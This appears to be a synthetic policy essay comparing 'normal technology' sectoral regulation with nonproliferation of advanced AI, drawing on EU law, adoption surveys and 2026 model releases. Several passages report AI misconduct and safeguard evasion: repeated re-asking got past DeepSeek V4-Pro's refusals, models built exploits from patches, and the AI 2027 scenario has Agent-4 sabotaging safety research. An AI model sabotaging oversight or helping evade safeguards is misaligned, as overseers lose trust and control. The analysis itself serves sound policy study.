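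Social media companies, by contrast, arguably gave safety too little attention, and regulators were slow to act. The algorithms that choose what users see are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social problems. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on them more. Narayanan and Kapoor's main explanation is that harm is hard to attribute. After a car crash, investigators can usually find out whether the product failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. If a teenager becomes depressed, nobody can easily tell whether a recommendation algorithm contributed, and researchers still disagree about the effects in general. Societies have also had more than a century to develop standards for transport, and in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

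Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A warehouse robot that breaks a worker's arm resembles transport, while a hiring tool that ranks older applicants slightly lower is closer to social media, because no single applicant can see the pattern. Regulators can make a company pay only for harm that someone can trace to it, so in cases like the hiring tool they can't do that until somebody gathers evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to collect evidence and require transparency while a new use is still spreading.

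"AI as Normal Technology" applies similar reasoning to competition between countries. A country that lets hospitals or power companies use unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself, so it has little reason to join a race to lower standards. The paper compares this to nuclear power, which never led to an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. The comparison covers only accidents, not military AI or cyberattacks, and it assumes that the damage stays within the country that took the risk.

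### Sharing the task among regulators

Narayanan and Kapoor favour polycentric regulation, in which several regulators share the task. If one is too lenient, another may still act. For self-driving cars, federal, state and local authorities in the United States set standards, gathered evidence and supervised companies, which always knew they could lose their licences. Narayanan and Kapoor would ideally like regulators to compete.

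Germany has adopted a modest version of sectoral regulation to enforce the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Federal Network Agency coordinates supervision and handles complaints, while the financial regulator BaFin is responsible for AI that banks and insurers use in regulated services. BaFin already knows how a bank decides on loans, which a new AI authority would have to learn. However, a company whose product serves both banks and other employers may have to deal with two authorities.

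The normal technology view also allows regulation further up the supply chain than the hospitals and banks that use AI, but its target there is market power. Ramzanali (2025) divides AI into chips, cloud computing, models and applications in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the cloud market, and Ramzanali says that cloud companies have favoured firms they invested in over other startups when allocating computing resources. He compares them to American railroads, which held 90 percent of the market in coal at the start of the 20th century, until states and then the federal government passed laws against discriminatory pricing. For cloud companies, he suggests similar rules against discrimination, requirements that services work together, or a forced separation of their businesses.

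### "High-risk" categories and the EU's timetable

The AI Act covers all sectors, but many of its duties depend on what a system is for. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticise laws that label whole domains, such as insurance, hiring or welfare benefits, as high-risk. Within an insurance company, one AI system may decide whether to pay a claim while another turns scanned forms into text. These two tasks may differ far more in risk than insurance does from another industry. AI will also create tasks that no legislator has thought of, and a broad category may misclassify them. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to laws that distinguish only between fully automated decisions and all others, because a company gains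 nothing under such laws by developing a better form of human oversight.

This criticism only partly applies to the AI Act, because the Act's examples are narrower than whole domains. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as *AI In HR* describes it, how much a system influences employment decisions also matters. This should make it easier to apply different rules to a tool that ranks applicants and one that scans their documents. But a system can be high-risk even when a human formally makes the final decision, so a company may improve its oversight considerably and still have the same duties.

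These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that the act lists by use | Recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement | December 2, 2027 |
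| Products, or safety components of products, under EU product law | Medical devices, toys, lifts | August 2, 2028 |

The first group would otherwise have had to comply from August 2026. The EU postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. It chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are not ready. Outside the public sector, systems on the market before these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

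*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo 2026) argues that the act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the delay only gives the EU more time. The delay does not fix badly drawn categories. Even where the categories make sense, it leaves job and loan applicants without the act's high-risk protections for another 16 months.

### Removing obstacles to adoption

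Narayanan and Kapoor think society need not choose between regulation and diffusion, because a good rule can make people more willing to use a technology. Their first example is the American ESIGN Act of 2000, which helped people trust digital transactions by making electronic signatures and records legally valid. Their second is small drones, which were in an unclear legal position until the Federal Aviation Administration set rules for the industry in 2016. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly, and new uses appeared in several industries. A business can hardly plan around a technology if it does not know whether using it is legal, though falling prices may also have contributed to the growth in drones. Liability for harm that AI causes is now similarly uncertain.

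Another proposal is compulsory negotiation between news publishers and AI companies, supervised by a regulator. Publishers can't bargain collectively with these companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor call many of the existing deals exploitative. The negotiations could produce fairer terms and make publishers, many of which are wary, more willing to let chatbots use their articles.

Governments can also invest in what Narayanan and Kapoor call the complements of automation, which become more valuable or necessary as automation increases. These include training, digital records, open government data and a reliable electricity grid. Private companies tend to spend too little on some of them because the benefits also go to others. Businesses do seem to want training, at least. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 77 percent of 2,473 surveyed business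 owners, who had all completed a Goldman Sachs programme, said additional training and resources would help.

Narayanan's lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, summarize this part of the program as "Promote diffusion, not innovation". Diffusion and innovation are hard to separate in practice, because a better grid powers the data centres that train new models as well as those that run existing ones, and wider adoption gives AI companies more revenue to spend on research. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would have few objections to open data or workforce training but might worry about energy policy.

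Wider adoption will leave some people worse off. Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen social safety nets, partly to reduce public anxiety about AI, and they suggest that governments consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be careful in their own use of AI. New York City released a chatbot without adequate testing, and it told businesses to break the law. But waiting is also risky. Tax and welfare rules are so complicated that people already ask commercial chatbots about them. If public agencies offer nothing better, private companies will take over part of the agencies' work with less accountability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Nicholas Bagley, who warns that agencies that follow elaborate procedures to appear legitimate can lose their legitimacy if they do their jobs badly.

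### What the adoption figures show

Sectoral regulation works only if regulators have time to notice problems before a technology is widely used. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and say they have seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevents it. They call the rate of adoption a key metric to track.

The most frequent figures on AI adoption come from the US Census Bureau, which asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share of employers using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to the results reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, half would use it by late 2029.

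Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that earlier results are not comparable, because until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services" and since then it has asked about any business function. An executive order in October 2026 led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question and add a note explaining the change. The next two surveys found 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name has not obviously affected the answers.

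Other surveys produce much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census results with two other surveys, one of workers and one of business executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on Census data, also weights firms by their number of employees. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey.

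| What the figure counts | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the last two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| The same, firms with at least 250 employees (average of six surveys) | To October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| US firms that used AI, weighted by employees | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
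| US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US workers whose employer has adopted AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May–June 2026 | 89% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

Company size explains part of the difference. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while more than half of employees work for firms with 250 or more, and these larger firms use AI most. Allen thinks differences in who is sampled and counted are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that weighting by employees raises the Census figure only from 18 to 32 percent, far below the executives' 78 percent, so much of the gap must have other causes. Allen mentions some possible ones: businesses may take the Census question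 to mean only substantial use, some respondents do not know what their colleagues do, and executives may feel pressure to say their company uses AI.

The figures on depth of use are more consistent, and they support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three functions or fewer. Allen reports that only 12 percent of workers used generative AI daily in the week before the November survey. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86 percent of the business owners used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

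McKinsey's survey found a similar gap between use and results. Among respondents from large organisations, the share expanding their use of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own) rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while in smaller organisations it stayed at 22 percent. Eighty percent of respondents said AI made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. The roughly 6 percent that reported large gains differed from the rest partly in having redesigned their work around AI, as factory owners eventually did with electricity. This is only a correlation, and the gains are respondents' own estimates, but it is what Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts.

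Use would also be shallow in the first years of a fast transition, so the data cannot yet distinguish a transition that takes decades from one that takes, say, ten years. One way to detect an acceleration is to compare businesses' plans with results, as a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study described by TechInformed did with the Census data. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, businesses had expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. So far, adoption has been about as fast as businesses expected, or slower.

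The figures also provide little information about dangerous uses. Health care and social assistance businesses use AI slightly more than average, at 27.6 percent in early October 2026, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption where errors are serious. This doesn't necessarily contradict their prediction, because a clinic that uses AI to write letters counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients. To test the prediction, the Census Bureau would have to ask about particular tasks.

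Slow diffusion is even weaker evidence against the intelligence-explosion view. In *AI 2027*, the decisive progress happens inside one company while most of the economy has barely changed.

### AI that no sector regulator oversees

The main objection to the sectoral approach follows from that scenario. When a laboratory uses an AI system only for its own research, no patient, borrower or passenger is involved, so no medical, financial or transport regulator has a reason to examine it. The AI Act does not obviously fill this gap. Its scope provision, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to providers who place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there. Even if a laboratory's own use counted as putting a system into service, AI research is not among the Act's high-risk uses. Laws aimed specifically at the developers of the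 most advanced models can have a wider scope.

General-purpose agents are also difficult to regulate by sector. A person might ask a single agent to choose health insurance, move savings and complete a tax return. A different authority oversees each activity, but none is responsible for the agent as a whole, and a flaw in it could cause errors in all three. Unlike a hospital or a bank, the person who deploys the agent may be unable to check its work.

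The EU has responded by centralising some supervision. According to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, the amended law gives the EU's AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company provides both. That puts one authority in charge of many products from the largest AI companies. This move away from polycentric regulation is understandable, because sector regulators would each see only part of the product.

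Narayanan and Kapoor's reply follows from their view that risks arise mainly in deployment. A model that only writes research code cannot deny anyone a loan or crash a car, and sector regulators can intervene once an organisation wants to use it for lending or driving. By the same reasoning, a bank remains responsible for checking a payment whether the customer or the customer's AI agent requests it.

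The reply works well for most agents, because money, medicines and legal rights still pass through institutions that regulators know. When a flaw affects many sectors at once, authorities need to coordinate to some extent, but they can share reports of failures without giving one of them control over everything.

This argument is less convincing for laboratories. A company that lets an AI system write its software, run experiments and use its network has already deployed it, even if no one else uses it. The system can cause harm outside the company before any release, as incidents during internal testing in 2026 showed. It can also shape the next model in ways that sector regulators would discover only after that model had reached the hospitals and banks they oversee.

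Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-driving car companies became more careful because accidents happened on public streets and an authority could take away their licences. When something fails inside a laboratory, the company may be the only one that knows, but much of the harm would fall on people outside if the failure became serious. This makes laboratories more like social media than like cars, and by their reasoning, regulators should gather evidence about them early. A consistent policy of regulating use would treat AI research as a high-risk use, with inspectors who understand it as well as medical regulators understand hospitals. The transparency rules that Narayanan and Kapoor already support for developers would be a start, but a company that only has to publish information still decides for itself whether to continue.

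## The case against nonproliferation, and the replies

Nonproliferation policies try to keep the number of people with powerful AI small, while resilience and sectoral regulation are policies for a world in which many people have it. To limit access, governments can restrict exports of hardware or software, require licences to build or distribute powerful models, or ban open-weight models.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that nonproliferation policies look appealing, and possibly necessary, to anyone who expects superintelligence. If only a handful of actors control powerful AI, a government can watch them. They still oppose nonproliferation, with limited exceptions, because they think that governments could not enforce it for long and that it would make society more fragile in the meantime.

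### Whether governments can keep AI scarce

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build advanced AI has already spread. Many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods, and a government or a rich company can easily afford to train even a leading model. Restricting the technology would therefore take unprecedented coordination between countries.

Events since 2025 support this argument as it applies to companies and states. Several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which do not need an American licence to publish. But a terrorist group is unlikely to train a leading model itself, however much researchers publish, so it has to steal one or wait until someone releases one. For this threat, the release decisions of the few organisations that can train such models matter more than how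 widely the knowledge has spread.

There is good evidence that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability is falling. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained it with about a tenth of the compute used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card reach the level of the best models within a year or less. To keep a given level of ability scarce, a government would have to control more and more computers every year. Restricting only the newest and most expensive models would delay the spread of each ability but not prevent it.

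Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that enforcement would have to become harsher, because criminals can ignore licensing rules and monitoring data centres becomes impractical once training is cheap. In their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson, they say officials might decide which models a company may release, restrict open-weight models, and even limit access to capable models that run on a company's own servers. They see early signs of this in the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and in rumours about licensing. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries.

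A later episode fits their prediction. In *The Anthropic Fable Farce*, Goertzel describes how Anthropic took its Fable model offline for everyone because of limits on foreign nationals' access. Goertzel, a dual citizen of Brazil and the United States, did not know whether he was allowed to use it. He thinks such a policy would logically end with people uploading their passports to use the latest model. The withdrawal was temporary. 9to5Mac reported the release of an upgraded version, Fable 5.1, in September 2026.

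How harsh enforcement must become depends on its goal. A government that wants to keep a capability from everyone indefinitely must keep extending its controls as costs fall. If it only wants to give defenders six months to prepare, it can let each restriction expire.

### Concentration and shared weaknesses

Nonproliferation could also do harm even if it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same few models, so that attackers could exploit a flaw in one model across every product that uses it. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran the same system.

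The comparison with Windows is imperfect. Each Windows computer had its own copy of the software, which someone had to update, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every customer at once. Open-weight models are more like Windows in this respect, because their developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. But a shared flaw in a hosted model is still dangerous until the company notices it, and the company gains market power whether or not its model is secure.

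Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that if only a few companies know how to build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that some safety research requires. The AI Security Institute confirms that some safety research, including some of its own, requires a model's weights. Governments could require companies to give outside researchers access, but those researchers would still depend on the companies' cooperation.

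Narayanan and Kapoor see nonproliferation as a mindset as well as a policy. Developers act on this mindset when they remove dangerous knowledge from a model, prevent customers from modifying it, or train it to apply a central safety policy because they do not trust users to do so. These choices shift control from users to the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some of them also give AI systems more autonomy and access to resources, and so increase the risk they are meant to reduce. This is plausible for a system that makes safety decisions on its own, but the argument does not clearly apply to removing dangerous knowledge, which makes a model less capable.

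Their last objection is that a leak does more damage where governments have relied on keeping models scarce and neglected other defences. In discussing the American reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model, the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from improving cyber infrastructure.

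Restriction doesn't have to crowd out other defences, because licensing officials and hospital IT staff do different work. The appearance of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 drew attention to defence. According to the AI Security Institute, it led to international warnings, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defences. However, repairing a hospital's network costs much more than issuing a warning.

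### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Thompson argued that AI may justify "extraordinary" action by governments but did not define the term. In their Knight First Amendment Institute reply, Kapoor and Narayanan define it by three features:

- The intervention is precautionary. It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before there is clear evidence that the harm will occur.
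- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A limit on releases affects the companies that build a tool and everyone who would have used it honestly.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

Kapoor and Narayanan treat this as a spectrum. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. They also consider a precautionary measure more extraordinary if a less restrictive one could deal with the same risk.

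These features alone do not separate the measures Kapoor and Narayanan oppose from those they support. They want better screening of synthetic DNA orders, but a law requiring it would act before an attack and burden companies that have done nothing wrong, so it would have two of the three features. Such a law is easier to justify than a ban on open-weight models mainly because screening delays or blocks a few suspicious orders, while a ban would take a widely useful tool away from everyone. How a measure is adopted also does not determine how much it restricts. A licensing law that Congress passed after a long debate would follow the normal process but could restrict far more than a narrow executive order.

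Kapoor and Narayanan accept some limited measures. They place AI companies' voluntary commitments to pre-release model evaluations low on the spectrum, and think these could give defenders more time if done well. They consider export controls on chips a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, but expect them to do little to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible. They see some short-term value in limiting access to advanced models, but object to making such limits the main defence or extending them whenever a capability threatens to spread.

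### Encryption and enriched uranium

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is encryption. The American government feared that encryption software would help criminals communicate in secret, so it restricted exports of the software, proposed compulsory back doors through which officials could read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

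They also recall a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime by giving instructions. This moved the burden from everyone who published such information to those who intended to help a criminal.

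The encryption case shows that a government can underestimate the benefits of a technology it wants to restrict, and that software is difficult to contain. However, encryption mainly protects the people who use it. It made criminals harder to catch but did not give them a new weapon. An AI model that finds software flaws is directly useful for attack as well as defence, and a model that could help design a pathogen would resemble encryption even less. The precedent is therefore a stronger argument against broad limits on coding tools than against a narrow limit on biological capabilities.

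Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to show what effective nonproliferation requires. Enforcement has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It worked to some extent because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no equivalent, although some supporters of controls say advanced chips play that role. They also point out that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years. AI will not be the last powerful digital technology with harmful uses, so they fear that treating each one as abnormal would permanently expand government power over what people can build and publish.

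### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most detailed case for nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is the founder of the data company Scale AI. They rely on deterrence to restrain rival states, but they think terrorists are too unpredictable to deter, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A similar group might kill far more people if AI guided it through designing a pathogen and obtaining the materials.

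Their program covers three things that a terrorist might acquire:

- **Chips.** Governments would keep track of advanced AI chips and prevent smuggling.
- **Model weights and research ideas.** Companies would protect these against hackers and disloyal employees, with help from intelligence agencies.
- **Access to public models.** Companies would block dangerous requests and verify the identity of customers, such as virologists, who need sensitive functions.

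Hendrycks and his co-authors do not try to hide all of this from China. They estimate that security good enough to stop a superpower could take years to build and would drive away much of the industry's talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. In effect, they accept Narayanan and Kapoor's objection for powerful states. Their narrower goal of stopping terrorists is easier to enforce, because a terrorist group lacks a government's money and hardware.

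Hendrycks and colleagues use the same test as Narayanan and Kapoor, the offence-defence balance. They would let a technology spread widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They agree that software like the Chrome browser can be resilient because it gets frequent updates. But power and water systems may go unpatched for years because operators cannot shut them down or because the company that wrote the software has gone out of business. They think attackers also have a significant advantage in biology, because a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a cure.

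For this reason they propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. This directly answers the question of where supporters of restriction would stop. But the line is hard to draw. Hendrycks and colleagues report that by 2025 some leading systems without safeguards had outperformed experts on numerous virology tests. If test scores determine what counts as expert, open-weight models may have crossed the line already. If the standard is practical help in a real laboratory, someone has to run slow and expensive experiments before a government can apply the ban.

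Hendrycks and colleagues expect every safeguard to have gaps, so they want several layers. But if a thief published a model's weights, some of these layers would fail together, because nobody could check who used the model and users could remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. The remaining barrier would be the need for hardware, which becomes less of an obstacle as smaller models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this that society should not depend on secrecy, while Hendrycks and colleagues infer that it should guard the most dangerous models more carefully. A government could act on both conclusions.

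The two sides are closer on licensing than the word "nonproliferation" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that traditional licences suit AI, because good practice can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest that the law presume developers partly responsible when someone uses their systems to cause severe harm, which would give companies a reason to keep improving safeguards.

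### How far behind open-weight models are

A restriction on closed models keeps a capability scarce only until an open-weight model matches it. Researchers have measured that interval in several ways.

| What the tests measure | Date of result | How far open-weight models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
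| Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | AI Security Institute |
| Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AI Security Institute |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure is an average since January 2026. The gap on Epoch AI's index was about 8 points that month, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Because the tests differ, the results do not show a clear trend. Together, they support Kapoor and Narayanan's description of the gap as months rather than years, though it is larger in cybersecurity than in general ability.

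*How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests may underestimate Chinese models, because researchers often run these models through outside companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies may run them less well. The AI Security Institute likewise says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

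An average can also hide large differences on the hardest tasks. The British institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, but could not carry out the hardest steps of an attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

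The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, may explain the pattern. If so, restricted release has the added benefit of making those answers harder for outsiders to collect, so they might take longer to match Mythos than they took to match earlier models that were for sale.

Both sides have good arguments about open weights. Open models let a hospital keep patient data on its own computers, and they let researchers study and adapt them. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that the alarm over Mythos turned many unknowns into one broad recommendation that could weaken cybersecurity. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* emphasizes that no laboratory can enforce safeguards once people have downloaded a model. The AI Security Institute easily confirmed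 this when it tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

A national ban would mainly affect the country's own developers. DeepSeek published V4-Pro under a permissive licence on April 24, 2026. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* observes that the American government cannot apply any rules it makes for Mythos to weights that are already available for download. An effective ban would need China's agreement, which Hendrycks and colleagues hope a shared fear of terrorism would bring about.

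### Restricted releases in 2026

AI companies themselves started to restrict their most capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted researchers and organisations. *Too dangerous to release* reports that Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, expected more such releases.

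OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI released the model widely, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. This approach lets ordinary customers use the model for other purposes, but it relies on safeguards that a clever user may get around. Withholding the whole model is safer in that respect, but it deprives the public of those other uses.

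A company that restricts its own product is not using government power, so these restricted releases are not extraordinary interventions in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense. They still give the company considerable influence. Roughly 50 organisations had the advantage of early access to Mythos, and by the end of April there was a dispute over extending access to about 120. The Stimson Center warns that such releases could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies.

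Project Glasswing helped defenders find flaws, but repairs did not keep up. Its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by May 22, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. Tech Jack Solutions reported at the time that Anthropic would not release models of this class to the public until defences were much stronger, and that it had set no date. Tying the delay to defenders' progress makes more sense than setting a fixed period. But Anthropic can control only its own models, and open-weight developers are free to ignore the condition.

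### What a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if nonproliferation can gain only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for the capability to spread. The AI Security Institute also describes the gap as a short time to prepare. Others think even a short delay is valuable.

The following illustration compares delaying attackers' access to a model with repairing systems faster. Suppose that 100 systems have a weakness that a new model can exploit, and that attackers get an equally capable open-weight model after four or seven months. Each month, organisations repair a fixed share, *r*, of the remaining vulnerable systems, so 100 × (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> are still vulnerable after *t* months. The last column is the total time that remaining systems stay exposed after attackers get the model, added up across each of those systems. On average, a remaining system is repaired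 after ten more months at a rate of 10 percent a month, and after five at 20 percent.

| Share repaired each month | Delay | Systems still vulnerable when it ends | Total exposure afterwards, in system-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 months | 66 | About 660 |
| 10% | 7 months | 48 | About 480 |
| 20% | 4 months | 41 | About 200 |
| 20% | 7 months | 21 | About 100 |

With slow repairs, three more months of delay protect another 18 systems. Doubling the speed of repair protects 25 more within the original four months. A government relying on delay alone would have to keep the model from attackers for about eight and a half months to get the same result. Faster repair has an even larger advantage in reducing total exposure, because it continues to help after the delay ends. Extending the delay cuts exposure by about a quarter, while doubling the speed of repair cuts it by more than two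 thirds.

This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's priorities but not a policy of resilience alone. Without a delay, all 100 systems are vulnerable on the first day, however fast the repairs. If nobody repairs anything, a delay only postpones the attacks. A restriction is therefore most useful when defenders get the model first, as in Project Glasswing, and use the delay to make repairs.

Real repairs are often slow. Most attacks exploit known flaws that companies have not yet repaired, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Security teams have to test each repair in case it crashes a system, and many repairs require them to shut something down. Some old systems may never get a repair. If that is true of 30 of the 100 systems, and each month organisations repair 10 percent of the others that are still vulnerable, 76 systems remain vulnerable after four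 months, and no delay can bring the number below 30. Those 30 need other protection, such as disconnection from the internet or replacement.

The illustration also leaves out new flaws, and a repair can help attackers by revealing what was wrong. Anthropic tested this by giving Mythos Preview recent security repairs and asking it to find ways to attack systems that did not have them yet. The model built eight working attacks from 18 repairs to the Firefox browser. It also built eight attacks that took full control of a computer, using 21 repairs to the core of Windows and without seeing the Windows source code. The slowest took 5.7 hours, according to Axios.

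Open-weight models can now do some of this too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in Firefox's code but had not yet sent them to users. Restricting access to Mythos does not protect against this kind of attack. Software companies can protect users by shortening the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

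Biology may be the hardest case for both sides. If preparing for a new pathogen closes only 1 percent of the remaining gaps each month, 93 percent remain after seven months. A short delay then achieves almost nothing, and a restriction would have to last for years to help much. That explains why Hendrycks and colleagues want a permanent ban on publishing expert-level virology models. It also means that nonproliferation would have to last longest in biology, while falling costs make it harder to enforce every year.

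## Oversight of AI research inside laboratories

Licences, export controls and limits on release affect who else can get a model, but not what its developer does with it. People who expect an intelligence explosion fear that, before any product exists, a model could break into other companies' computers or speed up research on its successor. They want outsiders to know what laboratories have built and how much of the research is already done by AI.

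In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that described full automation of AI research as close and dangerous. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" it. Fist and colleagues examined the letter's claims in their recommendations for the Institute for Progress (IFP). In the most worrying scenarios that IFP considers, every week or even every day would bring a jump in AI abilities as large as the one that came with Anthropic's Mythos model. A government that waited until then to start collecting information would probably be too late.

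### Who knows what in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project story includes several forms of oversight, and most fail. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. The President considers options including nationalising the company, but settles for stricter security requirements. When the government later demands security clearances for OpenBrain's staff, some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or influence because others fear they might become whistleblowers.

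In July, outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini one week before its release. One evaluator trains it further on public data about biological weapons and finds that it can then guide amateurs in designing them. OpenBrain releases the model anyway, relying on the model's resistance to misuse while it runs on the company's own servers.

The memo about Agent-4 is based on indirect evidence. Agent-4 does better on some safety research when researchers add random noise to its workings, which suggests that it has been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also give warnings, but these sometimes give false alarms. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, but the company's leaders keep it running because the evidence is inconclusive and their Chinese competitor is only two months behind. After the leak, researchers present the same case to the new Oversight Committee, which includes company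 executives and government officials. The chief executive proposes more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

Earlier disclosure would have informed Congress, America's allies and the public. But the President already knew a good deal, and OpenBrain's leaders knew more, and they chose to continue. To change that decision, a rule would also have to specify what happens when certain evidence appears.

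### What companies would disclose, and to whom

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025), Nick Marsh argues that the US government should first learn what is going on. He wrote that only a handful of people in its three branches understood the situation, while a significant part of AGI development was already secret. Most staff at the AI Futures Project, which published the piece as a guest post, tentatively agree with it.

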